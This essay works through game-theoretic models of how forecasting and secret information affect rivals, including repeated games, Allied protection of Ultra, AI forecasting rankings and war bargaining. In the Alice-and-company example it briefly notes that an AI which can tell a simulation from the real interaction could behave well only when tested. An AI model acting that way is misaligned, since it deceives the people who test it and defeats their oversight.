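In a zero-sum game, more information still never lowers the informed player's payoff, as Lehrer and Rosenberg explain. In the raiding game, Arden can hold its average loss to two-thirds of a wagonload, whatever Borland does, by guarding the northern pass two springs in three. Better forecasts don't take that option away, so they can't reduce the payoff Arden can guarantee itself. A player's equilibrium payoff in a zero-sum game equals the most it can guarantee itself, so Arden's equilibrium payoff can't fall either. This holds even if Borland knows everything about Arden's forecasting except the forecasts themselves.

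A player can gain a lot from knowing an opponent's choice in advance. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other and learn its choice before acting. The motivating case is an AI system whose source code others can run. In one of the games, both players pick a number from 1 to N, and one of them, the guesser, wins 1 if the numbers match and loses 1 if they don't. When N is 10, the guesser loses 0.8 a round on average without foresight, but wins 1 every round if it can simulate the other player perfectly without giving up any payoff.

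A forecaster may also gain from learning what a rival knows. *Value-based distance between the information structures* (2019) shows that a signal unrelated to the state of the world can be valuable in a zero-sum game if it reveals something about the other player's signal. For example, Arden might learn nothing new about the weather but discover that Borland has received a storm warning.

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) appears to contradict all this. It proves that almost every game, including zero-sum games, allows some small change that gives a player less information and a higher payoff. But it measures information by a single number, and a source that scores worse on such a measure can be more useful, as in the flood forecast example. Lehrer and Rosenberg, by contrast, compare two sources only when one is a garbling of the other.

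Although the informed player never loses in a zero-sum game, it gains less when the rival knows it is informed. Ponssard (1974), in *The Value of Information in Strictly Competitive Situations*, gives an example with two firms launching a new product. The market is equally likely to be bad or good. The leader sets its price, and the follower sees that price before setting its own. Their profits add up to 6 in a bad market and 9 in a good one whatever the prices, so the firms are only fighting over shares. These are the leader's profits:

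| Market | Both price low | Leader low, follower high | Leader high, follower low | Both price high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Good | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 |

If neither firm knows the state of the market, the follower does best by setting the opposite price to the leader's, and the leader earns 3.5 on average. The leader could instead commission a study that reveals the state of the market.

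If the follower doesn't suspect that the leader has studied the market, it keeps setting the opposite price to the leader's. The leader can then price high in a bad market and low in a good one, earning 3 and 6, an average of 4.5. If the follower knows about the study but not its result, it can infer the result from the same pricing. It then matches the leader's price in both markets. The leader earns 2 and 5, an average of 3.5, so it gains nothing from the study.

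In Ponssard's solution, the leader conceals part of what it has learned. It prices low in a random 8 out of 11 good markets and 2 out of 11 bad ones, so the follower can't be sure what a low price means. The leader then averages about 4.05. The study is worth 1 while it is secret and about 0.55 once the follower knows of it. Repeated play would give the follower more chances to learn from the leader's choices.

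### Foresight that a rival knows about

Outside zero-sum games, gaining information can leave a player worse off. Bertschinger and colleagues illustrate this with two manufacturers of the same good. To add numbers to their example, suppose the price is 12 minus the total quantity produced and production costs nothing. If the firms choose their quantities at the same time, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

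If one firm instead sees the other's quantity before choosing its own, the firm that moves first produces 6, knowing that the other's best reply is 3. The price falls to 3, and the first firm earns 18 while the better-informed firm earns only 9. The informed firm would like to announce that it will ignore what it sees and produce 4 anyway. But its rival has no reason to believe this, because once the rival has produced 6, the informed firm would earn 9 by producing 3 and only 8 by producing 4.

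The same problem is clearer in the game of *Chicken*, named after a dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. In this table, each player's outcomes are ranked from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with Borland's payoff first.

| | Arden swerves | Arden drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Borland swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Borland drives on | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Arden can foresee what Borland will do, and Borland knows it. If Borland swerves, Arden will drive on and Borland will get 2. If Borland drives on, Arden will foresee it and swerve, because 2 is better than 1, and Borland will get 4. Borland therefore drives on, and Arden, foreseeing this, has to swerve.

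If we treat the ranks as payoffs, Chicken without foresight has an equilibrium in which each driver swerves half the time and averages 2.5. Foresight that Borland knows about lowers Arden's payoff to 2. Kovařík and colleagues point out that in games like this, the effect of prediction depends on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached, and that prediction can even help the predictor. It can in some of the games they list. For example, if two friends want to meet but prefer different cafés, both may do better when one can foresee the other's choice and follow. They also list Chicken, but foresight that Borland knows about can't help Arden there. A driver who swerves always gets at least 2, so every equilibrium of the original game gives Arden at least as much as it gets with foresight.

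The political scientist Steven Brams called this the *paradox of omniscience*. Brams (1983), in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, considers the 78 games in which two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes without ties (2×2 strict ordinal games). In six of them, including Chicken, if the opponent knows that a player is omniscient, the opponent gets its best outcome and the omniscient player gets an inferior one. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, add that all six games have two equilibria in which neither player randomises. In effect, the omniscient player's foresight lets the opponent choose between them. Brams found two further games in which the opponent does better than the omniscient player but doesn't get its best outcome, and both players would have preferred another outcome.

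Six out of 78 is about 8%, but real disputes are not random draws from Brams's list, so this is not an estimate of how often foresight backfires in practice. His paradox also compares the omniscient player's outcome with its opponent's, not with how the player would have done without foresight. In Chicken, though, the player usually would have done better without it.

Brams proposed resolving the paradox by letting the players move and countermove after their first choices. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, replies that the paradox has no resolution in normal games. Both may be right, since Brams changes the rules. For Arden, it matters whether the players in a dispute can change their choices, as two governments in a slow crisis may be able to do several times but two drivers about to collide cannot.

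### Secret foresight

Foresight helps Arden in Chicken if Borland does not know Arden has it. Borland still swerves half the time. Arden drives on when it foresees a swerve and gets 4, and swerves when it foresees that Borland will drive on and gets 2. Arden averages 3, compared with 2.5 without foresight and 2 when Borland knows about the foresight.

In *The Positive Value of Information*, Neyman (1991) shows that, in general, a player who alone gains information can't be worse off at equilibrium. The classic examples of harmful information compare the equilibria of two different games, one in which everyone knows that the player is uninformed and another in which everyone knows that it is informed. Both the player's information and the other players' beliefs about it change between those games. Neyman instead places both situations inside one larger game, in which the other players are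 unsure which situation they are in.

Chicken can illustrate the larger game. Suppose Borland thinks there is a probability r that Arden can foresee its choice. If Arden has foresight, Borland gets 4 by driving on and 2 by swerving, so driving on gains it 2. If Arden lacks foresight, driving on loses Borland at most 1, because it gets 1 instead of 2 when Arden also drives on. Driving on therefore has the higher expected payoff, whatever an Arden without foresight does, when 2r is greater than 1 − r, or r is above one-third.

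Once Borland's suspicion passes that level, Arden has to swerve and accept a payoff of 2, whether or not it has foresight. Below that level, the equilibrium in which Borland swerves half the time still exists, and Arden averages 3 with foresight and 2.5 without. So at any given level of suspicion, foresight never hurts Arden, as Neyman's result requires. A rise in suspicion does hurt Arden, and an undeserved reputation for foresight would do as much damage as a deserved one.

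Neyman's result holds only if the other players' information stays the same. A government can meet that condition for a while by hiding its forecasters, but not if it also sells their forecasts or enters them in a public tournament.

### Knowing the world but not the rival

Most forecasts are about the world, not the rival's choice. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) shows that a player who knows everything about the world can do worse than one who knows little. In the paper's example, two players each decide whether to invest in a project. If both invest, each receives the project's value. A player who invests alone receives that value minus 1, and a player who doesn't invest receives nothing.

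Suppose the value is −1, 0.75 or 2, each equally likely. One player knows the value, and the other gets a signal that is always bad when the value is −1, always good when it is 2, and equally likely to be good or bad when it is 0.75. In the only equilibrium, the poorly informed player invests when its signal is good, and the informed player invests unless the value is −1.

The two players do equally well when the value is −1 or 2. When it is 0.75, the informed player always invests but finds a partner only half the time, so it gets 0.75 or −0.25, an average of 0.25. The poorly informed player invests only when its signal is good, and then it always has a partner, so it gets 0.75 or nothing, an average of 0.375. The informed player knows the project's value but can't predict whether its partner will invest, because that depends on a coin toss the informed player can't see.

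Awaya and Krishna stress that this comparison between players doesn't show that the informed player would gain by knowing less. The result also depends on the numbers. If the middle value were below 0.5, the informed player would stay out when it occurred and would do better than the other player. Still, the example is relevant to what Arden could expect from having the best forecasters, whose good record on elections and harvests may not extend to predicting what Borland will do.

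Information about the world can also harm everyone if it spreads. In *A knowledge curse*, Basu and Weibull (2024) imagine two players who each choose A or B, with payoffs that depend on which of two equally likely phases the moon is in. In phase 1, each player does better with A whatever the other does, and both get 4 if both choose it. In phase 2, each player does better with B whatever the other does, but both get only 2 if both choose B, compared with 102 if both choose A.

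Players who can't tell the phases apart always choose A, because it is better on average. They get 4 or 102, depending on the phase, for an average of 53. If both learn to tell the phases apart, they choose A in phase 1 and B in phase 2, and their average falls to 3. Neither can avoid the loss by staying ignorant, because each player gains a little by learning the phase, whether or not the other has learned it. If only one player learns it, that player's average rises from 53 to 53.5 and the other's falls to 2.5. The ignorant player can then raise its own average to 3 by learning the phase too.

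The ability to predict another player's choice can also prevent a profitable partnership. Kovařík and colleagues describe two people who could start a successful business together, with one of them then protecting the profits with a password. If the other can easily predict the password, the first expects to be robbed and refuses to go into business. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) includes a game in which the informed player's opponent similarly chooses a safe option to avoid exploitation. The informed player would prefer not to have the information, or to be able to commit to ignoring it.

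### When prediction makes cooperation stable

In other games, a player should want its rival to know how well it predicts. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is considering letting a company's AI system manage her $100,000. If the AI cooperates, Alice and the company split a $50,000 profit equally. If it cheats, the company takes all $150,000. If Alice had no foresight, the company would cheat too often for the deal to be worthwhile, so she would keep her money in the bank.

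Now suppose she can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI and find out what it will do. In one equilibrium the company makes the AI cheat 7% of the time. Alice runs the simulation five times in six and trusts the AI blindly the rest of the time. Compared with no deal, Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. If the simulation cost $1,000, Alice would use it just as often, but the company would cheat only 1% of the time. (The equilibrium in which the company usually cheats and Alice walks away also survives, so foresight makes the deal possible without ensuring it.)

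The company benefits from being predictable. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) notes that someone in its position might make the AI easier to understand or even help pay for the simulation. The result assumes that the simulation is perfectly accurate, that only Alice can run one, and that the AI she simulates is the one she will deal with. It also assumes that the AI can't tell a simulation from the real interaction, because otherwise the AI could behave well only when tested.

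Brams and Kilgour ask how accurate predictions need to be. The table below uses the payoffs from one of their examples, but the story about a border truce is invented. Borland's payoffs again come first.

| | Arden stands down | Arden mobilises |
|---|---|---|
| Borland keeps the truce | 3, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Borland raids | 9, 2 | 1, 3 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If Arden stands down, Borland raids; if Borland raids, Arden mobilises; if Arden mobilises, Borland keeps the truce; and if Borland keeps the truce, Arden stands down. When both randomise, Borland averages about 2.14 and Arden 2.5. Both would prefer a truce with Arden's army at home.

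Suppose Arden predicts Borland's choice correctly with probability p, whichever choice Borland makes. It stands down if it predicts a truce and mobilises if it predicts a raid. Borland knows p but not the prediction. Its expected payoffs are

keeping the truce: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

raiding: 1p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 8p

Borland does better by keeping the truce when 2 + p is greater than 9 − 8p, or when p is above 7/9 (about 78%). If Arden is right 80% of the time (p = 0.8), Borland gets 2.8 by keeping the truce and 2.6 by raiding. Borland therefore keeps the truce, Arden averages 3.4, and both do better than when they randomised.

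For the general formula, let a₁₁ and a₁₂ be Borland's payoffs in the top row, from left to right, and a₂₁ and a₂₂ its payoffs in the bottom row. Keeping the truce is at least as good as raiding when

a₁₁p + a₁₂(1 − p) ≥ a₂₂p + a₂₁(1 − p)

Now let Δ₁ = a₂₁ − a₁₂, which is what Borland gains by raiding when Arden predicts wrongly, and Δ₂ = a₁₁ − a₂₂, which is what it loses by raiding when Arden predicts correctly. The condition becomes p(Δ₁ + Δ₂) ≥ Δ₁. If both differences are positive, the threshold is

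p = Δ₁/(Δ₁ + Δ₂)

In the example, Δ₁ is 9 − 2 = 7 and Δ₂ is 3 − 1 = 2, which gives 7/9. The more tempting a surprise raid is, the more accurate Arden has to be.

Of the 78 games, 57 have no outcome that is best for both players. Brams and Kilgour find eight of these in which accurate enough predictions sustain an otherwise unstable cooperative outcome. In five, as in the truce game, no pair of fixed choices is stable. In the other three, the predicted player has a dominant strategy that leads to a worse result for both players, and good predictions give that player a reason to abandon it. If the ranks are used as payoffs, the accuracy threshold is 50% in the five games and 75% in the three.

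One problem with the model is that it assumes Arden always acts on its predictions. If Borland is sure to keep the truce, every warning of a raid is a false alarm, and Arden gets 1 by mobilising when it could get 4 by staying at home. Arden will be tempted to ignore the warnings, and if Borland expects that, it will raid. The truce therefore depends on Arden binding itself to respond to every warning, for instance through standing orders that Borland knows about. Borland also has to know how accurately Arden predicts Borland in particular, which a public tournament score would not show.

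The same formula gives the accuracy at which foresight backfires in Chicken. With the payoffs in the earlier table, both differences are 2, so Borland drives on as soon as Arden's predictions are better than a coin toss. If a crash is worth −100 instead of 1, Δ₁ is 103 and the threshold rises to 103/105, or about 98%. Below that, Borland swerves for fear that Arden will wrongly predict a swerve and drive on. An Arden that is right 80% of the time would average 3.8, close to the best possible result, but would lose that advantage if its accuracy rose above the threshold. This again assumes that Borland believes Arden would act on its prediction, even though a mistake could kill them both.

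Brams and Kilgour apply their model to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They argue that if the Soviet Union was going to withdraw its missiles, American leaders preferred a blockade to an air strike, which would have looked like an unprovoked attack. This ranking makes the crisis one of the eight games, rather than the game of Chicken that many analysts have taken it to be. On their account, President Kennedy chose the blockade because he predicted that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would back down, and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles partly because he knew how good American intelligence was.

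The evidence for the rankings is reasonable. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and adviser, warned that an immediate attack would be "a Pearl Harbor in reverse". The evidence that prediction decided the outcome is much weaker. In the model the two sides choose independently, but Khrushchev could see the blockade before he decided, and the governments exchanged messages and concessions throughout. Brams and Kilgour write that President Kennedy was "predicting, or at least hoping" that the blockade would work, and at the height of the crisis he put the chance of war at between a third and a half.

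## How using a forecast reveals it and rivals catch up

Borland could learn Arden's forecasts without spies by watching Arden's granaries, because Arden stores grain only in autumns when its forecasters put the chance of a closure at 80%. If there is still grain to buy once the granaries start filling, Borland can save 5 million crowns a winter too, without paying any forecasters.

This copying would end Arden's lead over Borland, although Arden would still save as much as before. When the two compete for the same prize, Arden could lose the gain too. Hart describes the dilemma in *Non-Zero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*: people who know more than others do better by using what they know, but using it reveals it.

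### A secret that lasts one season

The game theorists Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns studied this dilemma between 1965 and 1968, in research on arms-control negotiations. Aumann's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* collects their papers. In the basic model, chance picks one of several zero-sum games, and only one player learns which. The two then play that game repeatedly, and each sees the other's moves.

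Suppose Borland owns two fishing grounds, and a shoal of herring has settled permanently in one of them. Arden's forecasters know which one. Borland thinks the two are equally likely. Every season Arden's boats poach in one ground, and Borland's only patrol ship guards one. Borland sees where the boats went but not what they caught. These are Arden's catches, in boatloads:

| Where the herring are | Where Arden fishes | Borland patrols south | Borland patrols north |
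|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | 1 | 0 |
| North | South | 0 | 0 |
| South | North | 0 | 0 |
| South | South | 0 | 1 |

In a single season, Arden should fish where the herring are. Borland has to guess where to send its patrol, so Arden averages half a boatload. But Arden's boats show Borland where the herring are, and if Arden keeps going back, the patrol will be there in every later season. Over ten seasons, Arden would average only 0.05 boatloads per season.

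Arden does better by tossing a coin each season to decide where to fish. It then picks the right ground half the time, and the patrol is elsewhere half the time, for an average of a quarter of a boatload. Arden could do the same if it knew nothing about herring. Over a long contest it can't beat that average, so its knowledge ends up worth nothing.

### Aumann and Maschler's theorem

Let p be the probability that Borland gives to the herring being in the north, and let u(p) be the value of the game when nobody uses any further information. Fishing north while Borland patrols south is then worth p on average, and fishing south while Borland patrols north is worth 1 − p. Arden's best plan is to fish north with probability 1 − p, which earns the same wherever the patrol goes:

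u(p) = p(1 − p)

At p = 1/2 this is 1/4. It falls to zero when Borland is certain where the herring are.

Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value of the game is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u, written cav u. A function is concave if a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. The graph of cav u is like a string pulled tight over the top of the graph of u. The herring curve is already concave, so cav u equals u and the long-run value is u(1/2) = 1/4.

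The string appears because Arden can control what Borland learns. By letting its choices depend partly on what it knows, Arden can move Borland's belief from p to either p₁ or p₂. The average of these two values, weighted by how likely each is, must equal p, because if Borland expected its belief to rise or fall on average, it would already have adjusted it. Arden then stops using its knowledge and earns u(p₁) or u(p₂) from then on. Its average payoff is the height at p of the straight line joining those two points on the curve, and Arden can get the height of any such line by choosing p₁ and p₂.

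It can't do better for long, because every use of the knowledge moves Borland's belief, and a probability has only so far to move. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, an encyclopedia article with the same title as Aumann's book, turns this into a limit on the average payoff over T rounds:

v_T(p) ≤ cav u(p) + M × Σₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) / √T

Here M is the largest payoff in the game, ignoring sign, and pₖ is the starting probability of state k. For the herring, the last term is 1/√T, so knowledge can add at most 0.1 per season over 100 seasons and 0.01 per season over 10,000.

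Lehrer and Rosenberg showed that Blackwell's ranking of information sources carries over to these long games, though a better source may not leave Arden any better off, as with the herring. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) shows that the most the informed player can guarantee is still cav u when the players' long-run goal is something other than their average payoff.

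### Five rounds in a laboratory

Few real contests last 10,000 rounds. In a short one, Arden can hide its knowledge and use it only in the last season, when Borland has no time left to respond. In *Using or Hiding Private Information*, Jacquemet and Koessler (2011) had 33 pairs of people at the University of Strasbourg play an abstract version of the herring game. Each pair played 20 games of one to five rounds. In a separate group, neither player knew the state. The table gives average payoffs per round, divided by ten to match the herring game.

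| Rounds | Informed player, in theory | Informed players, in the laboratory | Uninformed players, in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.462 | 0.219 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.314 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.353 | 0.285 |
| 4 | 0.321 | 0.309 | 0.247 |
| 5 | 0.307 | 0.265 | 0.210 |

The informed players did better than the uninformed ones in games of every length, but they failed to ignore what they knew. In the two-round games, they lost a significant part of what they could have earned as a result. Their opponents didn't take full advantage of what the informed players revealed. Governments may be equally slow to notice such information. If so, an advantage would last longer than the theorem implies, though five rounds between volunteers is weak evidence for that.

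### Secrets that survive use

Reversing the signs of the payoffs changes the answer. Suppose Arden sends one merchant ship each season through either of two channels, and only Arden knows which one has a cove where a Borland gunboat can lie in wait. Arden loses the ship if it sends it through that channel while the gunboat is there, and otherwise loses nothing.

Arden should use the other channel every time. Borland will soon realise why, but it cannot attack ships there, so Arden never loses one. If neither side knew about the cove, Arden would have to choose at random and would lose an average of a quarter of a ship a season. In this game u(p) = −p(1 − p), a curve that sags between its ends, and the string over it is a flat line at zero. The knowledge is therefore worth a quarter of a ship in every season of the game. It keeps its value because Borland has no useful response, whereas Borland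 could respond to the herring secret by moving its patrol.

In some games it is best to reveal part of a secret. In another of Aumann and Maschler's examples, Arden chooses a row and Borland one of three columns, and the two states are again equally likely:

| State | Arden's choice | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A | Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| B | Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
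| B | Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If Arden reveals the state, Borland chooses the middle column in state A and the left column in state B, and Arden gets nothing. If Arden reveals nothing, Borland chooses the right column, where Arden's gains and losses cancel out on average. Suppose instead that Arden picks a row at the start and keeps to it, choosing top with probability 3/4 in state A and 1/4 in state B. When Borland sees top, it thinks A is 75% likely. The three columns then give Arden 3, 1 and 1 on average, so Arden averages at least 1 a round whichever column Borland chooses. Bottom works the same way, with A and B swapped.

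All these examples assume that the hidden fact never changes. Most forecasters make new forecasts about new events, which is more like predicting where herring will go next. Suppose the shoal stays where it is from one season to the next with probability a, and otherwise moves to the other ground. Renault reports that for a between 1/2 and 2/3, the long-run value of always knowing where it is equals

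a / (4a − 1)

If the herring are equally likely to stay or move (a = 1/2), Borland learns nothing about this season from last season's fishing, and Arden averages half a boatload a season. If Arden's forecasts were right only 80% of the time, it would still average 0.4. With perfect knowledge, Arden also averages 0.4 if the herring stay two seasons in three, and 0.25 if they never move. The averages between those two cases are hard to calculate, and in 2018 Renault still posed the case where the herring stay nine seasons in ten as an open question. Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan (2019) found in *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* that when the state changes slowly, the informed player should alternate between hiding and revealing what it knows. While it hides, the rival's knowledge goes out of date.

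An actor that keeps making good forecasts about new events is therefore in a much stronger position than one that knows a single secret. But its forecasting method may also be a secret that loses its value once the rival learns of it.

### Protecting Ultra

The Allies had this problem in the Second World War with intelligence from the enemy's most secure ciphers, which they code-named *Ultra*. The messages brought new information every day, but if the Germans had realised that the Allies were reading them, they could have changed the ciphers and ended the supply.

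American and British authorities agreed strict rules for using Ultra. *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a secret review by the United States Communications Intelligence Board, reprints the March 1944 rules for Europe. Commanders could not attack a specific target at sea or on land that Ultra had revealed unless reconnaissance had also gone there, so that the enemy would have another explanation for the attack. Orders to units that did not know about Ultra could never give the exact time or place of an enemy operation. Because the enemy might capture pilots, officers briefing them could mention only details that the Allies might have learned another way. The War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944), which applied in the Pacific and Asia, had similar rules and added that staff should attribute the information to another source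 whenever practicable. Both sets of rules warned that "momentary tactical advantage" did not justify any risk to the source.

USCIB lists reconnaissance as one of five kinds of cover. Officers could also put the information into reports from prisoners or secret agents, some of them invented, or credit it to less secure enemy codes. They could include its conclusions in general summaries without naming the source, or issue orders that left out anything traceable. When officers at the US Sixth Army Group had urgent news for the French First Army, which was outside the secret, they usually managed to assemble a roughly accurate story from agents' reports and air reconnaissance.

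Sometimes commanders needed no special cover. Late in the war, Allied aircraft were attacking villages behind the German lines every day. When a decrypt showed a German division gathering in one of them, the air staff could add that village to the next list of targets. The attack revealed very little to the Germans because it was one of dozens.

The rules implied that a commander without a plausible cover had to leave the target alone. The accounts USCIB quotes are mainly about how officers found cover, so it is hard to tell how many attacks were called off.

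Secrecy also has more obvious drawbacks. Early in the war, the British disguised high-grade decrypts as reports from secret agents. Brigadier Tiltman, a British liaison officer, recalled that some unimaginative recipients threw them away as the "worthless product of untrustworthy scoundrels". According to a report on Ultra in the records of the US National Security Agency, army headquarters had to receive Ultra through a very secure but laborious cipher, even after the danger of the enemy overrunning them had largely passed. Staff with cipher machines could handle at least three times as many messages. A congressional inquiry into the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor found that US officials had guarded their decrypts of Japanese messages so closely that many policymakers in Washington never learned what was in them.

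The precautions seem to have worked. The US Navy gave its Atlantic commanders the positions of German submarines as estimates, supposedly based on radio direction-finding. According to USCIB, the Germans concluded that the Allies had invented better long-range detection devices. USCIB judged that the rules had protected the source while allowing the greatest possible use of it. USCIB had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the Germans' mistake is what we would expect if the cover stories were believable.

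### The Coventry story

The best-known story about protecting Ultra is almost certainly false. On the night of 14 November 1940, more than 500 German bombers attacked the English city of Coventry, killing 507 civilians (International Churchill Society, 2013). In the story, Prime Minister Winston Churchill knew from Ultra that the raid was coming and let the city burn so that the Germans would not suspect that their ciphers were broken.

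McIver's *Myth* (2002) traces the story to three books, beginning with *The Ultra Secret* by F. W. Winterbotham, a former air force officer. It spread in the 1970s, after Britain revealed it had read German ciphers. But according to The Week's *History detective*, the codebreakers responsible for the relevant cipher, "Brown", told the historian Michael Smith that they had failed to break it that day. War History Online's *Rumours That Churchill and British War-time Military Leaders Knew in Advance* reports that other historians and former codebreakers also reject the claim. They say the British had only vague information about a coming raid, and that Churchill went to London that evening because he and his advisers expected the bombers there.

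Some of the rebuttals come from Churchill's admirers. Richards (2013), who calls the story "verifiable bunk", complains that the BBC dismissed the Churchill Centre's view with "they would say that". But the BBC conceded that most historians disagree with the story, and the codebreakers' testimony does not depend on anyone's opinion of Churchill. The history podcast Anglotopia (2025) also discussed Coventry as a case of myth-making in an interview with Chris Smith, a historian at Coventry University. Coventry therefore gives no evidence of how much the British would have sacrificed to protect Ultra. The written rules are better evidence, and they concern passing up attacks on the enemy, a much smaller sacrifice than letting a city be bombed.

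### Rivals with the same forecasters

The Germans could have ended the Allies' advantage by changing their ciphers, without reading any Allied messages themselves. A rival can also respond by acquiring equally good forecasts, and with AI this has recently been quick.

For a time, a Google DeepMind system was the only entry above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary ranking, which scores new systems on dataset questions alone. By July 2026, 17 entries ranked above them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. These came from fewer than 17 companies, since one company, Torchcast, made the top three. Torchcast's method combines models it trained itself with others that anyone can buy.

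The main ranking was also close in July, when Cassi AI came first, just ahead of xAI and Google DeepMind. In January, Cassi had let the institute publish an outline of its approach. Its program breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it, has several models make forecasts, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. Cassi still came first after the outline was published, so either the unpublished details matter or rivals were already doing much the same.

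Forecasts are also cheap to buy. The AI forecast of respiratory infections mentioned earlier cost $8. At that price, a government could ask a thousand questions every day for a year for about $2.9 million. The $8 figure comes from one forecast by one system, but even if forecasts cost ten times as much, almost all governments could afford them.

Suppose Arden's AI is six months ahead of Borland's. Alexander estimates that specialised forecasting systems have roughly this lead over general models. If better forecasts make Arden's economy grow 5% a year relative to Borland's, it will gain about 2.5% in six months. Borland can then buy an AI as good as the one Arden had, and the gap stops growing. Arden could keep improving and stay six months ahead indefinitely, but the value of that lead would depend on how much AI forecasting improves in six months. If forecasting is approaching its irreducible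 error, a six-month lead will soon give Arden very little advantage.

### What could keep a lead private

Computing power might keep rivals out if accuracy kept rising with the amount spent on each question. At present prices, it does little to keep out a state that only wants to run existing systems. Training a new general model costs far more, and only a few companies and governments can afford it. They could have a real advantage if a much larger model forecast much better. The close scores at the top of ForecastBench give little reason to expect that, at least on that benchmark's questions.

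A company could also keep its best model to itself. Public rankings can't rule this out, since they include only systems that someone chose to enter. One of the July entries that beat the superforecasters on market questions was anonymous. Rivals couldn't buy an unreleased model, but they could watch what its owner did, as Borland watches Arden's granaries. If the owner traded, stockpiled or moved troops with unusually good timing, rivals would have good reason to suspect that it had a better model and to try to build their own.

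Secret data is harder to copy. Suppose Borland buys an AI system that reads every public source about the strait and forecasts 75% in half of all autumns and 25% in the other half. If these forecasts are well calibrated, Borland saves 2.5 million crowns a winter by storing grain only when the forecast is 75%. Arden uses the same system but also has an informant in the third country's navy, whose reports bring its forecasts to 80% and 20%. Arden still saves 5 million, so it keeps half of its original lead. More computing power would not give Borland the informant's reports. But Arden would need to protect him much as the Allies protected Ultra, because he would stop being useful once the third country identified him.

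## Bargaining with an opponent whose limits can be predicted

Suppose Arden's informant worked in Borland's cabinet office instead of a foreign navy, and could report how much Borland would give up to avoid a war. Arden could then demand exactly that much. How much this would help Arden depends on why states sometimes fail to agree even when both would lose by fighting.

### Why states miss deals that both would prefer

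Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so there should be a settlement that gives each side more than it could expect from fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two people dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum, so each can expect $30 from fighting. Any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

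More generally, let p be Arden's chance of winning a war over a prize worth 1, and let c_A and c_B be what the war would cost Arden and Borland. These costs are relative to the value of the prize, so a state that cares little about the prize has a high cost. War is worth p − c_A to Arden and 1 − p − c_B to Borland. If x is Arden's share in a settlement, both sides prefer the settlement to war when

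p − c_A < x < p + c_B

Arden's reservation point is p − c_A, and Borland's is p + c_B. The result assumes that neither government enjoys gambling and that the sides can divide the prize. Fearon thinks they usually can, because states can add money to a deal or link one dispute to another. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

One common explanation for war is that both sides expect to win. If each of the two people dividing $100 felt sure of victory, each would value fighting at $80, and no split could satisfy them both. But rational opponents would realise that they can't both be right, and could compare what they know. Fearon argues that they don't because each wants a better deal. Each therefore has a reason to exaggerate its strength and willingness to fight, or to hide its plans, and knows that the other does too.

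In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders took little notice, because Russia would have had a reason to say this even if it were bluffing. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Fearon proves a version of this for a model in which one side makes a single final demand. If the other side can first say anything it likes, with no penalty for bluffing, its statement changes neither the demand nor the risk of war (provided the side making the demand doesn't randomise). Mobilising troops is more convincing because a state unwilling to fight would hesitate to do it, but it convinces largely by making war more likely. A forecaster who could work out Borland's limits without relying on what Borland says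 would avoid this problem.

### One final demand

Suppose Arden would win a war with probability 0.6 and its losses from fighting would be 0.1, so war is worth 0.5 to Arden. Borland's losses from fighting are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4, and only Borland knows how large they would be. Arden demands a share x, and Borland either accepts or fights. Borland accepts if x is no more than 0.6 plus its losses from fighting.

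A demand of 0.6 is therefore safe. If Arden asks for more, the chance that Borland accepts is (1 − x)/0.4. Acceptance gives Arden x instead of the 0.5 it could expect from war, so its average result is

0.5 + (x − 0.5)(1 − x)/0.4

| Arden's demand | Chance of war | Arden's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0% | 0.600 |
| 0.70 | 25% | 0.650 |
| 0.75 | 37.5% | 0.656 |
| 0.80 | 50% | 0.650 |
| 0.90 | 75% | 0.600 |

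Arden's best demand is 0.75, which carries a 37.5% risk of war and raises Arden's expected payoff by only 0.056 over the safe demand. The risk exists because Arden can't tell a Borland that would fight from one that would give in, even though both sides are rational and judge the military balance correctly.

If Arden can predict Borland's cost exactly, it demands 0.6 plus that cost. Borland always accepts, and Arden gets 0.8 on average. Less exact forecasts also help. The next table includes one forecast that narrows Borland's cost to half of the range from 0 to 0.4 and another that narrows it to a quarter.

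| Arden's forecast of Borland's cost | Chance of war | Arden's average | Borland's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 0.656 | 0.278 |
| Which half | 12.5% | 0.706 | 0.278 |
| Which quarter | 0% | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| Exact | 0% | 0.800 | 0.200 |

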